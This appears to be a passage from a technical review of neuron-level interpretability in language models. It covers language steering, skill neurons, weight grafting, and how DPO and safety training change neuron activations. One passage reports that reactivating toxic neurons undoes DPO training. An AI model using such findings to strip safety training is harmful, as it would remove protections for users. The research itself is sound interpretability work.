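| Instruction in the target language | 67.3 | 88.9 |
| LAPE neurons | 80.1 | 84.2 |
| DiffMean | 84.5 | 83.1 |
| Probe direction | 48.6 | 15.0 |

DiffMean outperformed all other methods only in the Llama average, although the benchmark's abstract states that it does so consistently. In Aya, a model designed for multilingual use, a simple instruction did best, and steering with the neurons slightly outperformed DiffMean. The comparison also favours steering, because the results for each steering method use its best layer and strength, while the wording of the instructions stayed the same.

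Neurons and DiffMean did about equally well in many languages. In Llama, the neurons were slightly better for English and German but much worse for Danish (53.7 compared with 90.1). Related languages share many LAPE neurons, so raising the Danish ones may also have favoured Norwegian or Swedish. The probe directions again illustrate the difference between information a model encodes and information it uses. From layer 14 of Llama onward, probes identified the language with more than 99% accuracy, but adding their directions worked poorly for changing the language.

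Both internal methods did badly in Llama for languages with little training data. For Georgian, the neurons scored 27.4 and DiffMean 32.9, compared with 80.3 for an English instruction. In Aya, amplifying the Swahili neurons produced Swahili in 99.5% of answers, but the relevance of those answers was only 14%. With an English instruction, Aya answered in Swahili almost as often (98.8%), and relevance was 48%. The judge may not read Swahili well, but that would affect both methods. Amplifying the neurons therefore controlled the output language but produced worse answers than Aya could give in Swahili.

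## Skill neurons found with prompt tuning

Unlike parts of speech, grammatical number and language, the labels of many practical tasks aren't visibly marked in the text. A film review can be harsh without containing a negative word, and two sentences can contradict each other in many ways. Wang and colleagues looked for neurons behind such tasks in RoBERTa-base, a 12-layer model from 2019 that predicts hidden words. They adapted the model to seven English classification tasks by prompt tuning and found neurons whose activations predict the right label, which they named skill neurons.

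### Scoring a neuron on a soft prompt

A neuron has a different activation on every token, so it isn't obvious which activation should represent a whole sentence. Prompt tuning adds the same prompt tokens to every sentence, so activations can be measured at fixed positions. Wang and colleagues put 127 trainable vectors and a masked word in front of each sentence, and trained the vectors until the model filled in the masked word with the correct label, "Positive" or "Negative". RoBERTa's attention works in both directions, so the prompt tokens take in information from the sentence that follows them, and a neuron's activation on these tokens varies from sentence to sentence.

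Let a(p, x) be a neuron's activation on prompt token p when the model reads sentence x. The neuron's threshold on that token is its average over the training sentences:

t(p) = average of a(p, x)

The neuron predicts "positive" whenever its activation exceeds the threshold. Its accuracy on the validation sentences, with y = 1 for positive labels and y = 0 for negative ones, is

Acc(p) = share of sentences with [a(p, x) > t(p)] = y

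where the bracket is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. A neuron that is reliably low on positive sentences is as informative as one that is reliably high, so the score takes the better direction:

Pred(p) = max(Acc(p), 1 − Acc(p))

Wang and colleagues trained five prompts from different random starting points. A neuron's predictivity is the score on its best token in each run, averaged over the runs:

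Pred = (1/5) × Σᵣ max Pred(p)

where the maximum is over the tokens of the prompt from run r.

Suppose a prompt has two tokens, and a neuron's thresholds on them are 0.2 and 0.5. The validation set has five sentences.

| Sentence | Label | Activation on token 1 | Activation on token 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Positive | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 2 | Positive | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 3 | Positive | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 4 | Negative | 0.3 | 0.8 |
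| 5 | Negative | 0.0 | 0.7 |

On token 1, the neuron classifies sentences 1, 2 and 5 correctly, so its accuracy is 0.6. On token 2, it classifies only sentence 3 correctly, for an accuracy of 0.2, but reversing the direction raises this to 0.8. The neuron's score for the run is that of its better token, 0.8. If its best tokens in the other four runs score 0.8, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, its predictivity is the mean of the five scores, 0.8.

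Both the best token and the direction can change between runs. A neuron whose activation is high on positive sentences with one prompt and low on them with another can still get a top score. High predictivity therefore means that the neuron's activation predicts the label under each prompt, but not that a high activation indicates the same label under every prompt.

Wang and colleagues split tasks with more than two labels into yes-or-no questions and took the same number of neurons from each. MNLI, for example, has the same three labels as XNLI. One question separates "follows" from "contradicts", and the other separates "neither" from the other two labels. They still used the prompts for the original task.

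### One neuron compared with the whole model

The table gives accuracies in percent. For the two tasks with three labels, the "top neuron" is a pair of neurons, one for each question, and a small trained classifier combines them. The last column is explained below.

| Task | Labels | Model with tuned prompt | Top neuron | Pruned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 2 | 91.8 | 91.6 | 89.3 |
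| IMDB (film reviews) | 2 | 91.6 | 92.0 | 87.6 |
| Tweet (sentiment of tweets) | 3 | 70.0 | 56.0 | 69.0 |
| MNLI (relation of two sentences) | 3 | 76.8 | 74.7 | 70.0 |
| QNLI (does a sentence hold the answer?) | 2 | 85.7 | 86.0 | 81.0 |
| AG News (topic) | 2 | 98.8 | 98.9 | 99.8 |
| DBpedia (topic) | 2 | 99.7 | 99.8 | 99.0 |

On six of the seven tasks, one or two neurons predict the label about as well as the entire model. On the seventh, Tweet, they fall 14 points short. The two topic tasks are very easy because Wang and colleagues kept only two of the original topics in each, such as business and sports.

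Activations on prompt tokens proved useful for finding predictive neurons. On IMDB, taking a neuron's average or maximum activation over the words of the review, as earlier studies had done, yielded hardly any highly predictive neurons.

### Noise, related tasks and pruning

Wang and colleagues tested whether the model needs its skill neurons by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to those neurons' activations. On all seven tasks, accuracy dropped much further than when they added the same noise to random neurons. In the same test, the neurons ranked highest by an older "selectivity index" were no more important than random ones.

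Random neurons are an imperfect control here. Noise of a fixed size does more damage to a neuron whose activation normally varies little or whose output vector is long, and the skill neurons could differ from the rest in either way.

Similar tasks had similar neuron rankings. The rankings for the three sentiment tasks correlated more with each other than with those for other tasks, and the differences between types of task grew toward the upper layers. In the noise tests on Tweet, disturbing the top neurons for SST-2 or IMDB reduced accuracy much more than disturbing the top neurons for unrelated tasks. Wang and colleagues measured this effect as the area between two accuracy curves, one with noise added to neurons in the order of a task's ranking and one with noise added in random order. They then standardised the areas for each tested task, so the results show which rankings matter most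 to that task but not how large the differences are.

Wang and colleagues give two reasons for rejecting the simpler explanation that skill neurons respond to individual words. First, when they retrained the prompts to produce random words instead of "Positive" and "Negative", the neuron rankings hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.87. This is good evidence that the neurons don't depend on the answer word. Second, they listed the words most closely related to each top neuron and judged that these words don't convey sentiment. That is harder to accept for SST-2, where the ten words whose vectors point most strongly away from the top neuron's weights include "sham", "bogus", "uneven" and "unnatural", all of which a critic could use.

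Pruning comes closer to testing whether skill neurons are sufficient for a task. In the top nine layers, Wang and colleagues kept the 2% of neurons with the highest predictivity, about 550, and fixed all the others at their average activations. A neuron with a fixed activation adds a constant that can be folded into the layer's bias, so the model shrank to 66.6% of its original size and ran 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast on a single processor. Accuracy fell by 6.8 points on MNLI, 4.7 on QNLI, 4.0 on IMDB and one on Tweet.

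Wang and colleagues left the three lowest layers and all the attention heads intact. They also tuned the prompts on the pruned model, so the prompts could make up for missing neurons. The result therefore shows that a heavily pruned RoBERTa can still learn these tasks. Keeping a random 2% of neurons instead would show how much this depends on choosing the right ones.

### Whether the skills come from pre-training

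Prompt tuning doesn't change a skill neuron's weights, but the neuron's activation could still be informative only because of the tuned prompt. To test this, Wang and colleagues repeated the search with handwritten prompts, with prompts made of random vectors, and with random prompts in a model with random weights.

| Task | Random guess | Random model | Random prompt | Handwritten prompt | Tuned prompt |
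|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 50.0 | 52.8 | 78.1 | 83.3 | 91.6 |
| IMDB | 50.0 | 58.0 | 76.7 | 75.1 | 92.0 |
| Tweet | 33.3 | 48.3 | 48.2 | 48.6 | 56.0 |
| MNLI | 33.3 | 32.2 | 39.8 | 40.5 | 74.7 |
| QNLI | 50.0 | 54.3 | 69.5 | 65.2 | 86.0 |
| AG News | 50.0 | 62.7 | 96.0 | 95.9 | 98.9 |
| DBpedia | 50.0 | 60.9 | 98.8 | 99.2 | 99.8 |

On SST-2, pre-training accounts for most of the difference in accuracy. With random prompts, the top neuron's accuracy is 78.1% in the pre-trained model and 52.8% in a model with random weights. Topic classification shows the same pattern. Wang and colleagues conclude that pre-training most likely creates the skill neurons and that prompt tuning only reveals them.

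MNLI fits this account less well. Its top neurons reach only 39.8% accuracy with random prompts, against 74.7% with tuned ones, so even after pre-training, a neuron's activation predicts the label poorly until a prompt sets up the task. On Tweet, random prompts do no better in the trained model than in the random one. The random model's accuracy was 48.3% in all five trials, which suggests that the classifier gave the most common label each time.

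Wang and colleagues also trained RoBERTa with adapters and with BitFit, then added noise to the neurons they had found with prompts. Accuracy again fell much more than when they added noise to random neurons, and it again fell most when the neurons had been ranked on similar tasks. The neurons are therefore not specific to prompt tuning. The result doesn't extend to full fine-tuning, which can change the neurons themselves. Researchers have studied full fine-tuning by other means, such as grafting a few fine-tuned weights onto the original model.

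### How well useless neurons would score

The method picks the best of many neurons, on the best of many tokens, in the better of two directions, so some useless neurons will look good by luck. One can estimate how good they will look.

Call a neuron useless if the side of the threshold it lands on has nothing to do with the label. Assume that the two labels are equally common and that the results for different tokens, runs and neurons are independent. SST-2 has 13,470 validation sentences in this study, so a useless neuron's accuracy on one token varies around 50% with a standard deviation of

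0.5 / √13,470 = 0.0043

or 0.43 percentage points. The best of 127 tokens, in either direction, is on average about 2.8 standard deviations from 50%, which gives a score of 51.2%. RoBERTa-base has 12 × 3,072 = 36,864 neurons. After averaging over five runs, the luckiest of them would be about 3.7 standard deviations away, with a predictivity of 51.6%.

The assumptions are not exactly right. Tokens and neurons often behave alike, so there are fewer independent tries and the estimate should be lower. The five runs also share the same sentences, so a neuron could score well by chance in all of them, and averaging would then help less. But even the highest of all 127 × 5 × 36,864 scores (about 23 million) would be only 52.4%. Unequal labels matter more, because if 56% of the sentences were positive, a neuron that was above its threshold on nearly every sentence would score close to 56% without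 carrying any information about the label.

Luck therefore explains neither the 91.6% with tuned prompts nor the 78.1% with random ones, though it could nearly explain the random model's 52.8%. On IMDB, with 5,000 validation reviews, the best uninformative neuron would reach 52.6% by luck, and the random model's 58.0% is clearly higher. An untrained network still transforms its input, and some of its neurons will happen to respond to words more common in one kind of review.

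This calculation depends heavily on the size of the validation set, which will matter for adversarial data. With 150 sentences, the standard deviation is 4.1 points, and an average useless neuron would score about 61% on the best of 100 tokens.

### Neuron overlap and prompt transfer

A soft prompt trained on one task sometimes works on another. Su, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested this on 17 tasks in *On Transferability of Prompt Tuning for Natural Language Processing*. They used RoBERTa-large and the 11-billion-parameter version of T5, which processes a text with one stack of layers (the encoder) and generates its answer with another (the decoder). Prompts usually transferred well between tasks of the same type, such as two sentiment datasets, and poorly between tasks of different types.

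They then asked what predicts a successful transfer. They gave the model a prompt without any sentence and recorded which neurons in the top three layers had positive activations at the position where the model produces its answer. With 1 for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one, each prompt yields a vector s, and the overlap between two prompts is the cosine similarity of their vectors:

ON = (s₁ · s₂) / (‖s₁‖ × ‖s₂‖) = shared active neurons / √(n₁n₂)

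where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of neurons that each prompt activates. If one prompt activates 400 neurons, another activates 900, and they share 300, the overlap is 300/600, or 0.5.

For each target task, Su and colleagues ranked the other prompts by neuron overlap and by how well they worked on that task. The average rank correlation was 0.50 in RoBERTa-large and 0.37 in T5. Comparing the prompt vectors directly gave slightly lower correlations, 0.45 and 0.34. The correlation for neuron overlap was lower in larger T5 models. Su and colleagues suspect that large models have many redundant neurons, so two prompts can have the same effect by activating different ones. When they counted only neurons that were active under all three prompts trained for a task, the correlation in the large T5 rose from 0.37 to 0.46.

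Wang and colleagues removed irrelevant neurons more directly, by computing the overlap from only the 20% of neurons with the highest predictivity for the target task. On their seven tasks, this raised the average correlation from 0.53 to 0.71. The result is useful because predictivity is defined without reference to other tasks. With seven tasks, though, each correlation is based on the ranking of only a handful of prompts. Three of the tasks are also about sentiment and two about topics, so any measure that reflects the type of task will do fairly well.

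Su and colleagues also moved prompts between models by training a small network to convert RoBERTa's prompts into prompts for T5. When the network was trained on MNLI, the converted prompts reached 83% and 88% accuracy on two other tasks about sentence relations but were useless for sentiment. Transfer between models thus had much the same limits as transfer between tasks.

### A replication and a test on adversarial data

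Wang and colleagues studied skill neurons in only one model. In *On the Relationship between Skill Neurons and Robustness in Prompt Tuning*, Ackermann and Ohmer (2023) repeated the analysis in RoBERTa-base and extended it to T5-base, using 100 prompt tokens and eight datasets. In T5, they could search only the encoder because the prompt tokens are there.

Ackermann and Ohmer found a few highly predictive neurons in both RoBERTa and T5, mostly in the upper layers. The best neurons roughly matched the model's accuracy in RoBERTa, and matched it or fell slightly short in T5. Datasets of the same type again had similar neuron rankings. Activations are much larger in T5 than in RoBERTa, so noise of equal size would have affected the two models differently. Ackermann and Ohmer therefore set neurons to zero instead of adding noise. Zeroing the most predictive 1% to 15% of neurons lowered accuracy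 much more than zeroing random ones, and it hurt RoBERTa more than T5.

They then tested the prompts on *Adversarial GLUE* (2021), a benchmark of sentences that its creators altered to mislead language models. The alterations, such as typos, synonyms and distracting additions, are meant to preserve the right answer. They had trained the prompts only on ordinary data.

| Dataset | RoBERTa, ordinary | RoBERTa, adversarial | T5, ordinary | T5, adversarial |
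|---|---|---|---|---|
| QQP (do two questions mean the same?) | 87.1 | 37.2 | 88.7 | 59.2 |
| QNLI | 90.4 | 45.1 | 92.4 | 60.1 |
| SST-2 | 98.7 | 45.3 | 94.0 | 45.4 |

RoBERTa did worse than chance on all three adversarial sets. Ackermann and Ohmer say T5 did better than chance on two of them, QNLI and QQP, but only the QNLI result clearly supports this. The adversarial QQP set has a 59-to-41 split between its labels, so always giving the more common answer would score about the same as T5, which got 59.2%. The 98.7% reported for RoBERTa on ordinary SST-2 also looks doubtful, because Wang and colleagues got 91.8% with the same model.

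More surprisingly, nearly every neuron in both models had a predictivity on adversarial data that was higher than the model's accuracy. This is partly because predictivity is scored using the better direction, so it can't fall below 50%, while a model's accuracy can. Ackermann and Ohmer note that the effect remains without the choice of direction. But if a neuron's score is still that of its best token, small test sets would inflate it too. By the calculation above, a useless neuron could average about 61% on a set of 150 examples, which is more than T5's accuracy of 60.1% on adversarial QNLI.

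Comparing the rankings is more informative, because inflated scores alone wouldn't make two rankings agree. The rankings of neurons on adversarial and ordinary data correlated at 0.57 to 0.84 in T5, but only at −0.01 to 0.07 in RoBERTa. Some of the agreement in T5 may come from neurons that are never active and so rank at the bottom of every list, but a large difference between the models remained after Ackermann and Ohmer adjusted for this. Zeroing the neurons found on ordinary data also damaged answers on adversarial QQP and QNLI more than zeroing random neurons did in T5, but not in RoBERTa.

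Ackermann and Ohmer suggest that a model is robust if it keeps using the same skill neurons on altered inputs. Two models and three datasets are limited evidence for this, and the comparison is uneven because the benchmark's creators designed their attacks against BERT and RoBERTa. We would therefore expect RoBERTa to fail more often whatever its neurons do. The experiment does show that skill neurons found with ordinary sentences can lose both their predictive value and importance after small changes to the text.

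### Predicting a label and computing it

Predictivity is a correlation with the label, so a highly predictive neuron may encode information that the model doesn't use. The noise and zeroing tests show that the models use the top neurons as a group, but not that these neurons compute the sentiment of a review.

If attention heads and lower layers determine the answer by layer 8, any neuron above that layer that responds to the result will predict the label about as accurately as the model does. The close match between 91.6% and 91.8% on SST-2 and the concentration of skill neurons in upper layers are both consistent with this explanation. One could test it by comparing the neuron's errors with the model's. A neuron that follows the model's decision should get the same sentences wrong, while one that supplies a single piece of evidence should often get different ones wrong.

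Another concern is that predictivity uses activations on prompt tokens, while RoBERTa gives its answer at the position of the hidden word. Activations on prompt tokens can affect the answer only if a later attention layer carries them to that position. No attention layer follows the neurons in the last layer, so their activations on prompt tokens cannot affect the answer, however well they predict the label. These neurons may still matter at the hidden word's position, and disturbing them at every token would reveal this. But that test would not show that the prompt-token activations behind their high scores matter.

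### Skill neurons in generative models

Most current language models process each token using only the tokens before it, so a prompt at the start can't be influenced by the text that follows. *Auxiliary Metrics Help Decoding Skill Neurons in the Wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore puts 20 trained prompt tokens after the input. It uses a 1.8-billion-parameter version of Qwen 1.5 and replaces the yes-or-no label with any number that describes an example. A neuron's score is the correlation between this number and the neuron's activation on a prompt token, again using the best token.

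In one experiment, GPT-4 wrote questions and answers to involve either spatial reasoning or a metaphor, and the number recorded which. The top neuron's activations differed clearly between the two groups. This is weak evidence that the neuron is tied to a skill, because texts about boxes and tables also use different words from texts with metaphors.

Their arithmetic experiment needed no labels. The number was the model's loss, which is high when the model gives the right answer little probability. The ten questions on which the selected neuron activated least were all multiplications whose answer one can pick by the last digit. For example, the answer to 56510 × 52373 must end in 0. The researchers then found that activations differed between questions with and without this shortcut. The method led the researchers to a hypothesis they hadn't started with, which is probably its best use.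 It is unknown whether the model relies on the neuron to take the shortcut, because Zhao and colleagues measured only correlations and left causal tests to future work. The correlations were also moderate. In an experiment on sentence relations, the tenth-highest was 0.43, which corresponds to 18% of the variance.

In *Neuron Empirical Gradient*, Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga (2024) tested larger models without tuning any prompts. They compared two scores for each neuron, its activation and a score based on the gradient of an answer's probability, adjusted for the activation's sign. For each score, they used labelled examples to pick the most consistent neurons, then took a majority vote among them. The table gives the accuracies for Llama 3.1 8B.

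| Task | Model's own answer | Vote by activation | Vote by gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named entities | 81.5 | 82.6 | 83.3 |
| News topics | 77.0 | 88.3 | 81.2 |
| Paraphrases (PAWS) | 50.0 | 86.0 | 85.4 |
| Commonsense questions | 67.4 | 73.3 | 74.0 |
| Detecting hallucinations | 67.4 | 80.7 | 79.8 |
| Facts in several languages | 76.2 | 78.1 | 78.5 |

The paraphrase task shows that a model can encode much more information than it uses. The model did no better than giving the same answer to every pair, yet a vote among its neurons distinguished paraphrases from other pairs 86% of the time. The vote had the advantage of about a thousand labelled examples, so some of the difference may be because the model misinterpreted the instruction.

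The study also casts doubt on the idea of a small, distinct set of skill neurons. Most tasks needed no more than 256 neurons for the best accuracy, but many other sets would have done nearly as well. When the researchers ranked the neurons of Llama 2 7B and used successive groups of 64, accuracy declined only gradually down the list, and even the lowest groups beat random guessing. The neurons for paraphrases worked with different instructions and examples but much less well when the answer words changed. The methods may explain why this differs from the correlation of 0.87 in RoBERTa. Wang and colleagues trained new prompts for each set of answer words and used activations, whereas a gradient score depends by definition on the word whose probability it tracks.

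There is some causal work on generative models as well. *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention* (2025) finds that the distribution of a neuron's inputs to its nonlinearity depends on which skill the model is using. Its method, Neuron Adjust, shifts these inputs during inference toward the distribution for the skill one wants to keep. The paper reports that this removes the unwanted skill without training and with little damage to other abilities. The method intervenes on whole distributions, so it doesn't depend on finding a few decisive neurons.

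Neurons that control a behaviour in one task may not do so in another. *Neuron-Level Differentiation of Memorization and Generalization in Large Language Models* (2024) describes neurons that can switch a model from repeating memorised answers to generalising. Neurons found on addition problems made the switch in 65.9% of cases on a different task, which required inference from information in the prompt. Neurons found on the inference task made the switch in only 15.4% of cases on addition, though this was still better than random neurons. The paper suggests that addition is more tightly structured and therefore yields more specialised neurons.

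The dataset used to tune a prompt could limit transfer in a similar way. *Skill Neologisms* (2026) argues that prompt tuning on one task's data teaches patterns specific to that task rather than a skill that can be combined with others. If so, a neuron that scores highly with an SST-2 prompt may respond partly to how film critics write. One could look for a sentiment skill more strictly by tuning prompts on reviews of films, restaurants and laptops, and keeping only the neurons that score highly on all three.

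## What fine-tuning changes, and where

RoBERTa's skill neurons kept their weights during prompt tuning, but most language models in use have gone through fine-tuning, which can change every weight. Researchers can look for a behaviour added by fine-tuning by checking which weights changed, which neurons' activations changed, or which of these changes cause the behaviour, and these checks can give different answers.

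Suppose the residual stream has only two coordinates, a and b, and layer 5 contains two neurons with activations

h_P = ReLU(2a − b) and h_Q = ReLU(b)

The model's score for a swear word is 3h_P, so neuron Q does not affect it. Fine-tuning changes one weight in layer 2, which changes the stream entering layer 5 from (1, 1) to (1, 2.5).

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Activation of P | 1 | 0 |
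| Activation of Q | 1 | 2.5 |
| Score for the swear word | 3 | 0 |

The model stops swearing because P's activation fell from 1 to 0, although P's own weights are the same as before. Comparing weights shows a difference only in layer 2. Comparing activations puts Q above P, because Q changed by 1.5 and P by 1. But setting P back to 1 would bring the swear word back, while resetting Q would have no effect.

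### Copying a few weights into the original model

Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, looked for skills in the weights. They object to defining a skill by neuron activations because activations depend on the input and on many other weights. Their alternative, grafting, copies a few fine-tuned weights into the pre-trained model and checks whether the resulting model can do the task.

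Let θ_pre and θ_ft be the weights before and after fine-tuning, and let γ be a mask with a 1 for every weight to copy and a 0 for every other weight. The grafted model has the weights

θ_graft = γ ∘ θ_ft + (1 − γ) ∘ θ_pre

The aim is to find the mask with at most s ones that gives the lowest loss L(θ_graft) on the task. There are far too many masks to try, so Panigrahi and colleagues let the entries of γ take values between 0 and 1 and trained them:

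1. They started from a base mask γ_base, which marks the 0.001% of weights that moved furthest during fine-tuning.
2. They gave each weight i a trainable number Sᵢ and set γ = γ_base ∘ (1 − σ(S)) + (1 − γ_base) ∘ σ(S), where σ is the logistic function.
3. They chose starting values for S that made σ(S) almost zero, so γ began as nearly the base mask.
4. They took 100 steps of gradient descent on S while keeping θ_pre and θ_ft fixed.

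Raising Sᵢ adds weight i to the mask if it was outside the base mask and removes it if it was inside. Taking only a few steps keeps the mask small. For a weight outside the base mask, the chain rule gives

∂L/∂Sᵢ = ∂L/∂θᵢ × (θ_ft,ᵢ − θ_pre,ᵢ) × σ(Sᵢ)(1 − σ(Sᵢ))

The first two factors are a gradient multiplied by a difference, as in attribution patching, but for weights instead of activations. The method therefore favours weights whose change should lower the loss, not weights that moved a long way without affecting it. All three factors are tiny, which probably explains why the learning rate had to be as high as 10 million.

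### How much of the skill a graft keeps

Panigrahi and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on 13 classification tasks and allowed each graft at most 0.01% of the weights, or fewer than 8,500. The grafts kept at least 95% of the fine-tuned model's accuracy on all 12 tasks with large training sets (4,096-shot) and on 10 of the 13 tasks with small ones (64-shot). On the other three they kept 93% or 94%, although the paper reports at least 95% on every task.

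Comparing accuracies overstates how much of the fine-tuned model's skill the graft keeps, because guessing alone gets some answers right. On MNLI, where guessing gets a third right, the fine-tuned model scored 81.8% and the graft 78.0%. The graft therefore kept 95% of the accuracy but 92% of the improvement over guessing. On tasks with two sentences, the two models gave the same answer only 89% of the time.

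The grafts were better calibrated, meaning their confidence matched their accuracy more closely. If a model is 90% confident in a group of answers and gets 80% of them right, the calibration error for the group is 10 points.

| Task | Accuracy, fine-tuned | Accuracy, graft | Calibration error, fine-tuned | Calibration error, graft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 92.3 | 92.4 | 7.4 | 3.1 |
| AG News | 92.7 | 91.1 | 6.8 | 0.9 |
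| QNLI | 88.0 | 84.7 | 10.2 | 1.0 |
| MNLI | 81.8 | 78.0 | 14.8 | 1.5 |

Panigrahi and colleagues see this as a sign that grafting captures the core of a skill. A simpler explanation is that the fine-tuned model was overconfident, and a graft makes less extreme predictions because it contains only a fraction of the update. This can't fully explain the result, since BitFit also changes few weights and its calibration error on QNLI was 8.1.

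Grafts were also more accurate than fully fine-tuned models on some unfamiliar data. The QNLI graft was about five points better on two other datasets about sentence relations, and the graft for MPQA, which contains news text, was at least five points better on reviews. Grafting gave little or no advantage when the new data resembled the training data.

These experiments test whether the 8,500 weights are sufficient for the skill. To test whether they are necessary, one would reset them in the fine-tuned model and see whether it loses the skill. It might keep the skill if other weights can replace them.

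### Weights that moved furthest, and the choice of optimiser

Panigrahi and colleagues tested whether the weights that moved furthest carry the skill by making masks of only those weights. At small sizes, these masks did much worse than trained masks of the same size. Masks made only of biases also failed, even though BitFit succeeds by training only biases. So even if a model can learn a task by changing only certain weights, it does not necessarily use those weights when all of them are free to change.

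Sparse grafts also depend on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. The results above come from stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. When Panigrahi and colleagues fine-tuned on SST-2 and QNLI with AdamW, a standard optimiser for language models, they could not find sparse grafts that performed well. Sparse grafts returned once they added an L1 penalty on movement to the training loss:

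0.001 × Σᵢ |θ_ft,ᵢ − θ_pre,ᵢ|

With AdamW, a weight with tiny gradients can move nearly as far as one with large gradients. This probably spreads the skill over many small changes, each useless without the others. The L1 penalty discourages small weight changes that don't help. SGD and AdamW can reach similar accuracy, so two models may do a task equally well even though only one has a small graft. Whether a skill is localised in this sense therefore depends on how the model was trained as well as on the task.

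### Several tasks in one model

Panigrahi and colleagues next fine-tuned a single RoBERTa model on eight tasks at once and trained a separate mask for each task. The masks overlapped very little, though those for similar tasks shared somewhat more weights. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the tasks use separate weights. Two random sets of 8,500 weights out of 85 million would share about one weight, so even a small overlap can be far above chance. And if many different masks work for the same task, two masks trained for that task might also overlap very little.

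Testing each graft on all the tasks gives better evidence. They measured how much of the multi-task model's improvement a graft recovers:

relative gain = (P_graft − P_pre) / (P_multi − P_pre)

where P is accuracy on the tested task. A graft mostly helped its own task and a few related ones. The relationship wasn't always symmetrical. The graft for MRPC, a paraphrase dataset, helped with QQP's question pairs, but the QQP graft didn't help with MRPC. Combining the masks for a group of tasks recovered around 70% of the gains on those tasks and little on unrelated ones.

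Panigrahi and colleagues also repeated the multi-task experiment with AdamW. This time sparse grafts appeared without the L1 penalty. They speculate that learning several tasks at once makes a model more likely to separate them.

These masks all select individual weights rather than whole neurons. A neuron in RoBERTa-base has 768 input weights, 768 output weights and a bias, so 8,500 weights could make up five complete neurons or include just one weight from each of 8,500 neurons. Some of the weights can also be in the attention layers. As the toy example shows, the neurons that respond differently after grafting may not contain any of the copied weights.

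### Preference tuning and toxic language

Chat models usually go through several stages of further training. Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trains the model to imitate example answers. Preference tuning then uses comparisons between answers. A common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), takes a preferred answer y₊ and a rejected answer y₋ to the same prompt and minimises

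−log σ(β × [log(π(y₊)/π_ref(y₊)) − log(π(y₋)/π_ref(y₋))])

Here π is the probability under the model being trained, π_ref is the probability under a frozen copy of the original model, and β is a constant. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one.

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used DPO to make GPT-2 medium less toxic. They first trained a probe to recognise toxic comments from the last layer's residual stream, then picked the 128 neurons whose output vectors were closest in direction to the probe. Many of these vectors promote swear words or insults.

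DPO lowered the model's toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208 but barely changed its weights. Every part of the model, including the toxic neurons, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version. The toxic neurons' average activations fell because many small changes elsewhere shifted the residual stream so that it triggered these neurons less strongly, much like neuron P in the toy example. Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO bypasses the model's ability to produce toxic text without removing it, and showed that reactivating the toxic neurons undoes the training.

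A drop in activation doesn't show that these neurons account for the whole improvement. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested whether they do in GPT-2 and three newer models. They set selected neurons in the original model to their average activations after DPO and measured how far toxicity fell.

| Toxicity score | GPT-2 medium | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B |
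|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| After DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |
| Original, 256 toxic neurons changed | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| Original, four neuron groups changed | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |
| Original, small edits based on the probe | 0.203 | 0.241 | 0.216 | 0.125 |

The 256 most toxic neurons account for 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 but only 3% in Llama and 2.5% in Gemma. The original account was therefore incomplete even for GPT-2, the model it was based on, and it explains very little of the effect in the newer Llama and Gemma models.

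To find the rest of the effect, Yang and colleagues measured how much less each neuron writes in the toxic direction w after DPO:

Δᵢ = (hᵢvᵢ before − hᵢvᵢ after) · w / ‖w‖

The neurons with a positive Δᵢ fall into four groups, according to whether their output vectors point toward or away from toxicity and whether their activations were positive or negative before DPO. Changing all four groups matched or exceeded DPO's effect in GPT-2 and Mistral, and recovered 85% of it in Llama and 94% in Gemma.

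The four groups are much less selective than their name suggests. Together they contain every neuron whose contribution to toxicity fell, which is more than half of the neurons in each model. The experiment copies every change that reduces toxicity and omits those that increase it, so it is unsurprising that it sometimes beats DPO. Yang and colleagues also observe that activations fell for neurons pointing toward toxicity and rose for neurons pointing away from it, but a neuron with a nearly constant output vector cannot have a positive Δᵢ any other way.

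The last row of the table is stronger evidence because it uses no information from the DPO model. Yang and colleagues took the 55% of neurons in each group most closely aligned with the probe, then lowered each neuron's activation by 1% if its output vector points toward toxicity and raised it by 1% if the vector points away. These thousands of small changes reduced toxicity at least as much as DPO did. General text quality fell somewhat. For example, the overlap between Llama's continuations and real Wikipedia text fell from 0.225 to 0.196, compared with 0.221 after DPO.

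Both studies support the view that fine-tuning reuses existing neurons, since the neurons' weights barely change. The studies differ on how many neurons matter, and the evidence favours Yang and colleagues. However, both rely mainly on a single direction for toxicity. When Yang and colleagues used three directions in GPT-2, a neuron could promote one kind of toxic language and suppress another, so its group depended on the direction chosen.

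### Safety neurons

Safety training covers more than offensive language, and its effects appear over whole answers. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, therefore compared neurons while the model writes. They instruction-tuned Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, then trained them with DPO to prefer harmless answers. To score a neuron, they let the instruction-tuned model write an answer, had both versions read it, and computed

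change score = √(average of (h_SFT − h_DPO)² over the tokens of the answer)

They then tested the highest-scoring neurons with what they call dynamic activation patching. To generate each token, they ran the DPO model on the text so far, copied these neurons' activations into the instruction-tuned model, and added the token it predicted to the text. A separate model graded the safety of the finished answers.

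Chen and colleagues report that 20,000 neurons, or 3% to 6% of the total, restored over 90% of DPO's safety performance. The 90% figure is generous in some cases because it compares raw safety scores, and the instruction-tuned models already scored fairly well on some tests before DPO. The table instead gives the share of DPO's improvement that the neurons recovered, calculated from the paper's published scores.

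| Test set | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
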